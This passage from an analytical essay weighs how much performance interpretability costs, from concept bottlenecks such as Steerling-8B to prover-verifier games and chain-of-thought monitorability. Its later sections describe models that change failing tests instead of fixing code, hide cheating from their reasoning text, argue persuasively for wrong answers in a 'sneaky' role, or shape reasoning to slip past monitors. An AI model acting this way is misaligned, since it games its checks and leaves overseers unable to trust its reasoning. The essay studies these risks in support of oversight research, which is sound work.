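The total is 2.0, so the model predicts "liable", mainly because of the first concept. If a claims adjuster checks the text and finds that the customer broke no rule, she can set that score to 0. The total becomes −1.0 and the prediction changes to "not liable", without retraining.

Three concepts can't describe every accident, so this model will probably be less accurate than one that uses everything in the text. A common remedy is a residual, an extra channel that carries whatever the concepts leave out. If the residual adds 2.5 to the total, the total is 1.5 after the adjuster's correction, so the model still predicts "liable", and she can't tell why. The residual might reflect the weather, or it might reflect the customer's nationality, which the insurer may not be allowed to use.

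Information can also leak through the named scores, because training rewards a score for being useful whether or not it matches its name. If young drivers are liable more often, the score for breaking a traffic rule may come to depend partly on the driver's age. The sum would still be correct, but that score's name would be misleading.

### An insurance model restricted to eight concepts

Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built a concept bottleneck for a global insurance company. They started from BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they had trained to sort accident statements into "liable", "split liability" and "not liable". The restricted version works as follows:

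1. An expert defines eight concepts, such as "insured vehicle liable" and "claimant vehicle took no defensive action". Two contractors mark sentences that express them in 2,000 statements.
2. BERT turns each marked sentence into a list of numbers. The average for each concept is its prototype.
3. The model compares every sentence of a new statement with every prototype. A concept's score is its similarity to the closest sentence.
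4. Weights that start at +1 or −1 turn the eight scores into a prediction. Training can change the size of a weight but not its sign, so evidence that the insured driver is liable can never count against "liable".

They repeated the experiment on public beer reviews with ten concepts. The table gives accuracy in percent and the share of marked sentences for which the right concept scored highest. For sentences read in context, it shows the most accurate of three versions.

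| Model | Accuracy, insurance | Accuracy, beer | Right concept, insurance | Right concept, beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.7 | 84.2 | – | – |
| Unnamed concepts, each sentence read alone | 63.3 | 80.1 | – | – |
| Named concepts, each sentence read alone | 60.8 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 44.3 |
| Named concepts, sentences read in context | 66.3 | 85.1 | 19.8 | 20.4 |

Kenny and Shah report an average drop of 7.34 percentage points between the first and third rows. On the insurance task, where guessing would score 33 percent, the restricted model keeps about 78 percent of BERT's advantage over guessing.

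Most of this drop comes from reading each sentence alone. A model that does so but learns its own unnamed concepts already loses 4 to 5 points, and using named concepts costs another 2.5 to 2.7. Reading sentences in context recovers much of the accuracy on insurance and all of it on beer reviews. However, the right concept then comes first only about 20 percent of the time, probably because each sentence's numbers also reflect the text around it. The accuracy returns as the names become less reliable. (The paper's prose credits the 85.1 percent to a model without named concepts, but its results list it under named ones.)

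Eight of the company's claims adjusters then classified eight real statements each, half of them with the restricted model's help. They took an average of 110 seconds with help and 123 without, but the standard errors were 15 and 30 seconds, so the difference could easily be chance. Five adjusters were faster with help and three were slower. The paper's statistically significant result comes from comparing these two groups. Because people were sorted by whether they had become faster, the result provides little evidence about whether the model helps.

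Kenny and Shah conclude that people benefit from the restricted model despite its lower accuracy. But they compared it with no help, not with help from ordinary BERT, and they showed the adjusters both a prediction and a highlighted sentence. The study therefore can't show that naming the concepts makes up for the lost accuracy.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, applies the idea to text generation. Its developer, Guide Labs, sells interpretable models, and all the Steerling results here are the company's own. Guide Labs announced the release of the model's weights in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026), so other researchers can test it.

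Steerling is a diffusion language model. Instead of always writing the next token, it starts with a block of masked tokens and fills them in, several at a time. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, describes the concept module, which sits between the transformer and the output layer:

1. At each position, the transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h.
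2. A small network scores 33,732 named concepts from 0 to 1 and keeps the highest 32. Another scores 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels, and keeps the highest 128.
3. Every concept has its own list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each list by the concept's score and adds them up, which gives k for the named concepts and u for the discovered ones.
4. The residual is whatever is missing: r = h − k − u.
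5. The score of a possible token y is k·W + u·W + r·W, where W is the output layer's list of weights for y.

Because the last step only adds and multiplies, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a token's score. When someone asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to part of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". The explanation covers only the last step, since the transformer that produces h is as hard to interpret as any other.

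Guide Labs generated the names automatically and trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to label the training text. By rough arithmetic, running this labelling model added about 2 percent to Steerling's training compute. In a small study of 100 concepts, people judged whether the words most typical of each concept formed a recognisable idea. They said yes 55 percent of the time and called the words incoherent or noisy 17 percent of the time. In a blind comparison, they rated the automatic names slightly higher than names written by other people.

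The residual r is defined so that k + u + r always equals h, so the output layer receives exactly what it would receive without the concept module. The module describes the last step of the calculation without limiting it, so any performance cost has to come from training. Training adds losses that push h towards a form that concepts can describe, and it randomly omits parts of the residual, which discourages the model from relying on it.

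A strict bottleneck leaves out the residual. Guide Labs tried this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for the same model with a residual. Guessing scores 25 percent, so leaving out the residual removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this loss.

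The February announcement gives a more favourable result. Scores on several tests changed only slightly when Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished Steerling. However, Guide Labs had trained that model with a residual that sometimes had gaps. Neither experiment shows how much performance an 8-billion-parameter model would lose if it were trained without a residual from the start.

### Comparisons with other labs' models

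The next table compares Steerling with open models of similar size. MMLU tests academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge tests school science, and GSM8K tests school math word problems. The average covers seven tests, including three not shown.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 70.3 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 76.0 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
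| DeepSeek 7B | 75.4 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 79.1 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 81.2 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 70.5 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83.8 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Guide Labs emphasises that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, and that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of their average score. But Steerling is 15.7 points behind the best of them, and its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K. Without that test, Steerling averages 52.9, LLaMA2 54.0 and DeepSeek 54.6. A final stage of training on 150 billion tokens, with much more mathematics and code, raised Steerling's GSM8K score from 14.0 to 44.4.

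These figures can't measure how much interpretability lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data, compute and design. If Steerling had better data than LLaMA2, that could hide a 5-point drop caused by its concept module. A comparison with OLMo 2 could suggest a drop even if the module didn't lower scores.

### Runs with and without the concept module

Measuring how much the module reduces performance requires pairs of models that differ only in whether they have it. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, trained such pairs for Guide Labs at three sizes, both as diffusion models and as ordinary next-token models. Within each pair, average accuracy on five tests was nearly the same throughout training. As compute increased, loss also fell at a similar rate in both models. They therefore called interpretability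 a "fixed tax", a small overhead that doesn't grow with the model.

As they describe it, the module sends only k + u to the output layer, with no residual. That is hard to reconcile with the June report, which found a large penalty for leaving the residual out. But the same post's interpretability measurements compare the concepts with a residual, so the models may have had one.

The June report repeats the comparison with more runs. For each kind of model, Guide Labs trained several sizes at each of four compute budgets, took the lowest loss at each budget and fitted it with a formula of the form

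loss = a × (compute)^b.

| Kind of model | b without module | b with module | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

The models with the module improve faster than those without it, so b differs between them, which it would not if the module raised loss by a fixed percentage. Guide Labs attributes this to the concept library, which is the same size in every model. The module makes up 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but 4 percent of Steerling's, so it puts small models at a severe disadvantage that shrinks as models grow. By the report's formula, the module adds 3 to 4 percent to the compute per token at Steerling's size.

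This supports the claim that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale, at least over the range tested, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty is for a large model. A second formula fitted to the same runs implies that, with unlimited compute, next-token models would reach a loss of 1.19 with the module and 1.86 without it. Such a large benefit isn't credible, because an ordinary transformer can already produce the same h, so the fits are evidently unreliable far beyond the data.

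Steerling took about 760 times as much compute as the largest budget for models without the module, and the report compares the finished model only with other labs' models. Fits to the smaller models with the module predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and its actual loss was 2.72. The prediction was fairly close, which suggests that developers can use small concept models to plan a large one, but it doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done with the same data and compute.

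The pairs also don't measure any cost of choosing diffusion. Guide Labs chose it partly for interpretability, since a model trained on masked tokens learns what missing information looks like, which helps measure each word's influence in a prompt. The choice caused at least one temporary loss in performance. Late in the main training run, the schedule masked so many tokens that Steerling's MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. The final stage of training returned to lighter masking, and the score rose above its earlier peak.

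### How much passes through the concepts

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts explain, Guide Labs takes the sizes of the three terms in the token's score, ignoring their signs, and calculates

concept share = (|k·W| + |u·W|) / (|k·W| + |u·W| + |r·W|).

The concept share averages 87.6 percent in the finished model, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4 percent. The February announcement gives the figure for concepts as over 84 percent.

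The 87.6 percent includes both named and discovered concepts. If, for some token, the named concepts contribute 0.5, the discovered ones 6.5 and the residual 1, the concept share is 87.5 percent, although the named concepts supply only 6 percent. Discovered concepts are easier to study than a residual because each has a separate score, but someone still has to work out what they mean. A term that raised the scores of all tokens equally would also count towards the share, without affecting which token the model predicted.

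Editing a concept is a more practical test. To make Steerling write about a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's list of numbers to the transformer's internal state at several layers. Guide Labs calls this steering. A language model then rates the text from 0 to 2, both for how strongly it expresses the concept and for its quality. The table gives averages over 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality |
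|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, before the final training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the final training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than a prompt does, but the text is noticeably worse. Before the final stage, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, because the model had not been trained to respond to such changes. Evidently, a concept's presence in the sum is not enough to make it a reliable control. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond, and a separate experiment found that this training hardly affected scores on ordinary tests.

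### Whether larger models are easier to interpret

Guide Labs also claims in the June report that interpretability improves with scale. It tracked four measures: how accurately the model detects named concepts, how little the named and discovered concepts overlap, the concept share, and whether each concept raises the scores of tokens that fit its name. A language model rates how well the tokens fit the name from 1 to 5. All four measures improved with compute in both kinds of model, though the fitted curves explained only 50 to 73 percent of the variation between models.

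Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two kinds of concepts apart, while more data improved the match between concepts and their names. The analysis with separate effects explains 62 to 94 percent of the variation.

The one large training run gave less consistent results. Steerling's rating for how well its concepts matched their names rose to nearly 4 in the first third of the main run but was 3.73 at the end, despite hundreds of billions more tokens. The overlap between named and discovered concepts increased sharply in the final third. Guide Labs attributes this to heavy masking and to gradually replacing the model's concept scores with the correct labels less often. The final stage reduced the overlap and brought the rating to 3.77. Scale may well help,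 but a poor training schedule can outweigh the benefit.

An experiment with those replacements suggests that leakage can go unnoticed when developers look only at performance. When Guide Labs kept using the correct labels half of the time, a model of 1.5 billion parameters reached a rating of about 3.7 for how well its concepts matched their names. When Guide Labs phased out the correct labels completely, the rating stalled near 2.6, but test scores and loss were unaffected.

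These measures describe the part of the model that Guide Labs built to be readable. A larger model might use its named concepts more cleanly while the transformer that computes their scores becomes harder to understand.

### Designs without concept labels

Some academic groups have tried to make language models more readable without labelling concepts. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, explain each prediction by the words of the input. An ordinary layer multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a constant. A B-cos layer leaves out the constant and calculates

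(w·x) × |cos θ|^(B − 1),

where w has length 1, θ is the angle between w and x, and B is 1.5. If cos θ is 0.9, the layer keeps 95 percent of w·x, but if it is 0.1, the layer keeps only 32 percent. Training therefore favours weights that line up closely with the patterns that matter for the task. Without constants, the whole network's calculation for a given text reduces to a weighted sum over its tokens, so each token's contribution is exact.

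Wang and colleagues converted BERT to this form while training it on three classification tasks. Accuracy was about 1 percent lower than with ordinary training on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 percent lower on film reviews. They tested the explanations by masking the tokens that the explanations ranked as most important. On news topics, masking lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 64 points, compared with 58 for the best alternative explanation method on the same model. On hate speech, the figures were 60 and 45.

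The loss of accuracy is smaller than in Kenny and Shah's strictest model, but the explanation is less informative. It might highlight "red light" in an accident report without showing whether the model had inferred that the insured driver was at fault. The explanation also covers only a choice among a few classes, a much simpler task than writing text.

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) redesigns a model that writes text. It replaces attention, which compares every token with the others, with a set of learned vectors called prototypes, which the paper describes as shared channels that collect information from the text over short and long ranges and pass it on. Computation in this part of the model grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas computation for attention grows with the square of the length, so a text ten times as long takes ten times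 as much computation instead of a hundred times as much.

Some prototypes came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", although nobody had labelled the training text. Yordanov and colleagues report that changing prototypes can edit the model's behaviour in targeted ways, and that the model scales well and performs well on text generation and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The prototypes carry information between tokens inside the network, so they could reveal more of the calculation than Steerling's concepts, which explain only the last step. But researchers still have to work out what each prototype means after training.

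## Reasoning that a person or a weaker model can check

A developer can also constrain the text a network writes instead of its internals. Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. This text is legible if a reader can use it to check that the answer is right, and monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing.

A model might remember the answer to a mathematics problem from its training data and then write a clean derivation. The derivation is legible, because a reader can check each step, but it doesn't reveal where the answer came from. A coding model's notes might be full of abbreviations and false starts but include a plan to change a failing test instead of fixing the program. Nobody could use these notes to check the code, but an overseer could see what the model was about to do. Developers face different tradeoffs in making reasoning legible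 and in making it reveal what the model is doing.

### A prover and a much weaker verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a strong model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems in a way that a much weaker model, the verifier, could check. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The verifier stands in for a person checking the work of a more capable system.

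The method aims at two conditions. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even one from an equally strong model that is trying to convince it. Training approaches these conditions in rounds:

1. Collect correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds. Train the verifier to give the correct ones higher scores.
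2. Tell the prover to play one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. Train the prover by reinforcement learning. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it scores highly.
4. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round. Both models restart from their original weights.

The reward can lower accuracy because it discourages methods that reach the right answer in a way the verifier finds unconvincing. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to one problem, and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1. The average is 2. The first two solutions score above the average by 3 and 1, so their rewards are 3 and 1 if they are correct, and −3 and −1 if they are wrong. The other two score below the average and each get −1, whether or not their answers are right.

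The size of the verifier matters too. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. A verifier as large as the prover led to an accurate prover, but its solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check the work at all and that a large one is too easy for the sneaky prover to predict, though they may also have chosen poor settings for these runs.

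### The legibility tax

In OpenAI's prover-verifier study, training for correctness alone gave an accuracy of about 80 percent, and training for checkability gave about 60 percent, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). These figures imply that requiring checkable solutions doubled the share of wrong answers, from about 20 to 40 percent. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the checkable model achieved half of the improvement that came from optimising only for the answer. Together, the two descriptions imply that the model started at about 40 percent accuracy.

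Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax. They cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which defines a performance tax as the drop in performance that alignment causes compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike separates this from development taxes, such as researchers' time and compute, and from delays in deployment. The prover-verifier method also has a development tax, since it trains two models over several rounds.

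To test whether the solutions were also legible to people, the researchers hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge each one. Removing four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. Solutions from the final helpful prover were as easy to judge as the starting model's, although the prover was much more accurate.

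The correctness-only model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, which made its solutions longer. Later in training, much of its text was unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors had a limit of 45 seconds, so length alone could account for some of their errors. The test also left out about a third of the problems in each round, because the model's 128 attempts at them were either all correct or all incorrect. Legibility fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, so a sample that included easy problems might show a smaller difference.

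The 20-point gap is probably larger than it has to be. The helpful and sneaky provers were one network with two sets of instructions, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, perhaps because the two roles interfered with each other, in which case that part of the loss would be a failure of training. The researchers could also have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model's solutions were less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They also thought the comparison might be too pessimistic because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its proof.

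### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee separated the two jobs, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested:

1. Train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and then freeze it.
2. Train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working as a proof with the same answer.
3. Train the translator in a sneaky role too, in which it sees the correct answer and argues for a different one.
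4. Train a smaller verifier to tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, and repeat.

When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator still has to keep it, but loses reward if the verifier rates the proof as more convincing than average. This should prevent the translator from learning to make mistakes persuasive.

The solver and translator were copies of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

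| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, in a version of the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator lowered accuracy by one problem out of 1,024. It kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so accuracy could hardly have changed much. The 22.3 percent figure exaggerates the advantage over the older method, because the older method's prover kept only 27 percent of the improvement from training for correctness in Kim and Lee's version, compared with about half in the OpenAI study. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low score.

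They also ran no tests with people. They observed that the proofs generally became shorter and more structured during training, but this is much weaker evidence of legibility than 15,983 timed judgements. Their result shows that separating the jobs preserves accuracy, but it doesn't show how much legibility this adds.

Using a separate translator can reduce the legibility tax on accuracy, but it takes more compute. Each answer requires two pieces of text, and the translator is as large as the solver, so generating an answer takes about twice the compute if the proof is as long as the working. The translator also doesn't make the solver any easier to monitor. It only has to keep the answer and convince the verifier, so an overseer who wants to know how the solver reached its answer still has to read the original working.

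### Leaving the reasoning text alone

In 2025, OpenAI recommended that developers accept some lost performance rather than train directly on a model's reasoning text, so that the text stays informative. Suppose a coding model's reasoning sometimes mentions cheating on tests. If the developer penalises such reasoning, the model might cheat less. But because the penalty applies to the text, the model might instead stop mentioning the cheating and continue to cheat.

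Kirchner and colleagues had raised a similar concern the year before, warning that any training pressure on the chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intentions and might also limit its performance. If the second warning is right, a model can perform better when its reasoning is left alone. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from across the field, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitorability potentially fragile and asked frontier model developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

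Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers found a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful one that writes less. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more compute to run.

The compute for generating text is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, and one with 10 billion needs 12,000. The smaller model then uses 1.5 times as much compute, and its monitor has six times as much text to read. A company that answers millions of requests would need the extra compute for every one, whereas the extra compute for training a sparse model is mostly used once, by the developer. The smaller model can also replace the larger one only on problems it can solve at all, which may exclude the ones for which developers build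 their largest models.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a measure called controllability. Testers give a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question, and record how often it complies. A low score is reassuring for monitoring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request is less likely to produce reasoning that misleads a monitor.

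The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study of more than 13 frontier models from several developers. Most scored below 10 percent on following instructions about their reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.1 percent. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 38 to 69 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released with the study, controlled its reasoning in 0.3 percent of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

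Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

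For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, controllability rose from 1.7 percent in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent in Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. The March score for GPT-5.4 Thinking isn't directly comparable because it comes from longer reasoning, and controllability falls as reasoning gets longer.

Controllability is only a proxy for monitorability, though. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no more successful at getting past a monitor. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI says that its concerns come largely from tests in which researchers instructed the model to work against monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced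 about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as its predecessor. Performance and behaviour scores would not reveal a decline in monitorability, because both can improve while it happens. OpenAI writes that it takes the trend seriously and that preserving monitorability remains a core research goal.

### When lower loss makes monitoring harder

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes using two proxies, controllability and how much a model can do without a chain of thought. A monitor may have nothing useful to read if a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning. Lower perplexity before fine-tuning and some architecture changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI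 considers both proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor in this way as they become more capable.

The result for reinforcement learning differs from that of the March study, where reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards and which data it uses, so a developer can't assume that either result will hold for the next model.

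draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that perplexity before fine-tuning is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. This changes how the cost has to be counted. For sparse networks and concept models, a rise in pretraining loss was the price of readability. Here, reducing the loss seems to make the model's text less useful to a monitor, even if the developer never trains on that text. Preserving monitorability could then mean forgoing some of the improvement in loss, or paying for additional ways to monitor the model.

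The correlation doesn't show how large that sacrifice would be. Perplexity falls when developers use larger networks, more data or better designs, and these may affect unwritten reasoning by different amounts. A model that can solve an easy problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and may need to do so for hard problems.

### How much a monitor gains from the text

Losing performance to get readable reasoning is only worthwhile if the reasoning helps an overseer, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 percent of the cases that contained a violation when it saw only the record of actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). OpenAI's documentation doesn't give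 the number of cases or explain the result. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, so a monitor from a different family might have done better. Exame also cites other research in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

In an April 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent. These figures may understate how much the reasoning reveals. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

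### Almost free, for now

Readable reasoning arguably sacrifices almost no performance today. Developers already train models to write out their reasoning because it leads to better answers. Making that text easier to read can also reduce performance only slightly, as it did when DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. On this view, developers mainly need to avoid training that would make the text less informative.

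The objection is that restraint means giving up performance once a less readable design works better. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do more calculation before it writes a token. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra's own reasoning was not necessarily their main worry. They feared that OpenAI's choice would make the technique normal, and that other companies would extend it until no human could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. A company that declined to follow them would lose the design's performance or efficiency gains, and companies are less likely to adopt safeguards that require large sacrifices. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work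 on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which would require competitors to give up the same gains.

The evidence since September favours the objection. The low controllability scores in March gave little indication of what Astra would score half a year later. The November study also suggests that avoiding harmful training on the reasoning text isn't enough to preserve monitorability, because ordinary improvements in pretraining affect it too.

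Developers may be able to restore some of what they lose. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the average amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. For example, an observer who considers "yes" and "no" equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. If reading the reasoning raises the probability of "yes" to 90 percent, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits.

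The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning earlier training had made less monitorable, for example by compressing it. In models without such damage, monitors and probes became better at predicting unsafe responses. The method trains directly on the reasoning, which OpenAI advised against in 2025, but it doesn't use a monitor's verdict as a reward, so it doesn't reward text that merely looks harmless. It also adds a training stage, and its value to a developer will depend on how much accuracy the model keeps afterwards.
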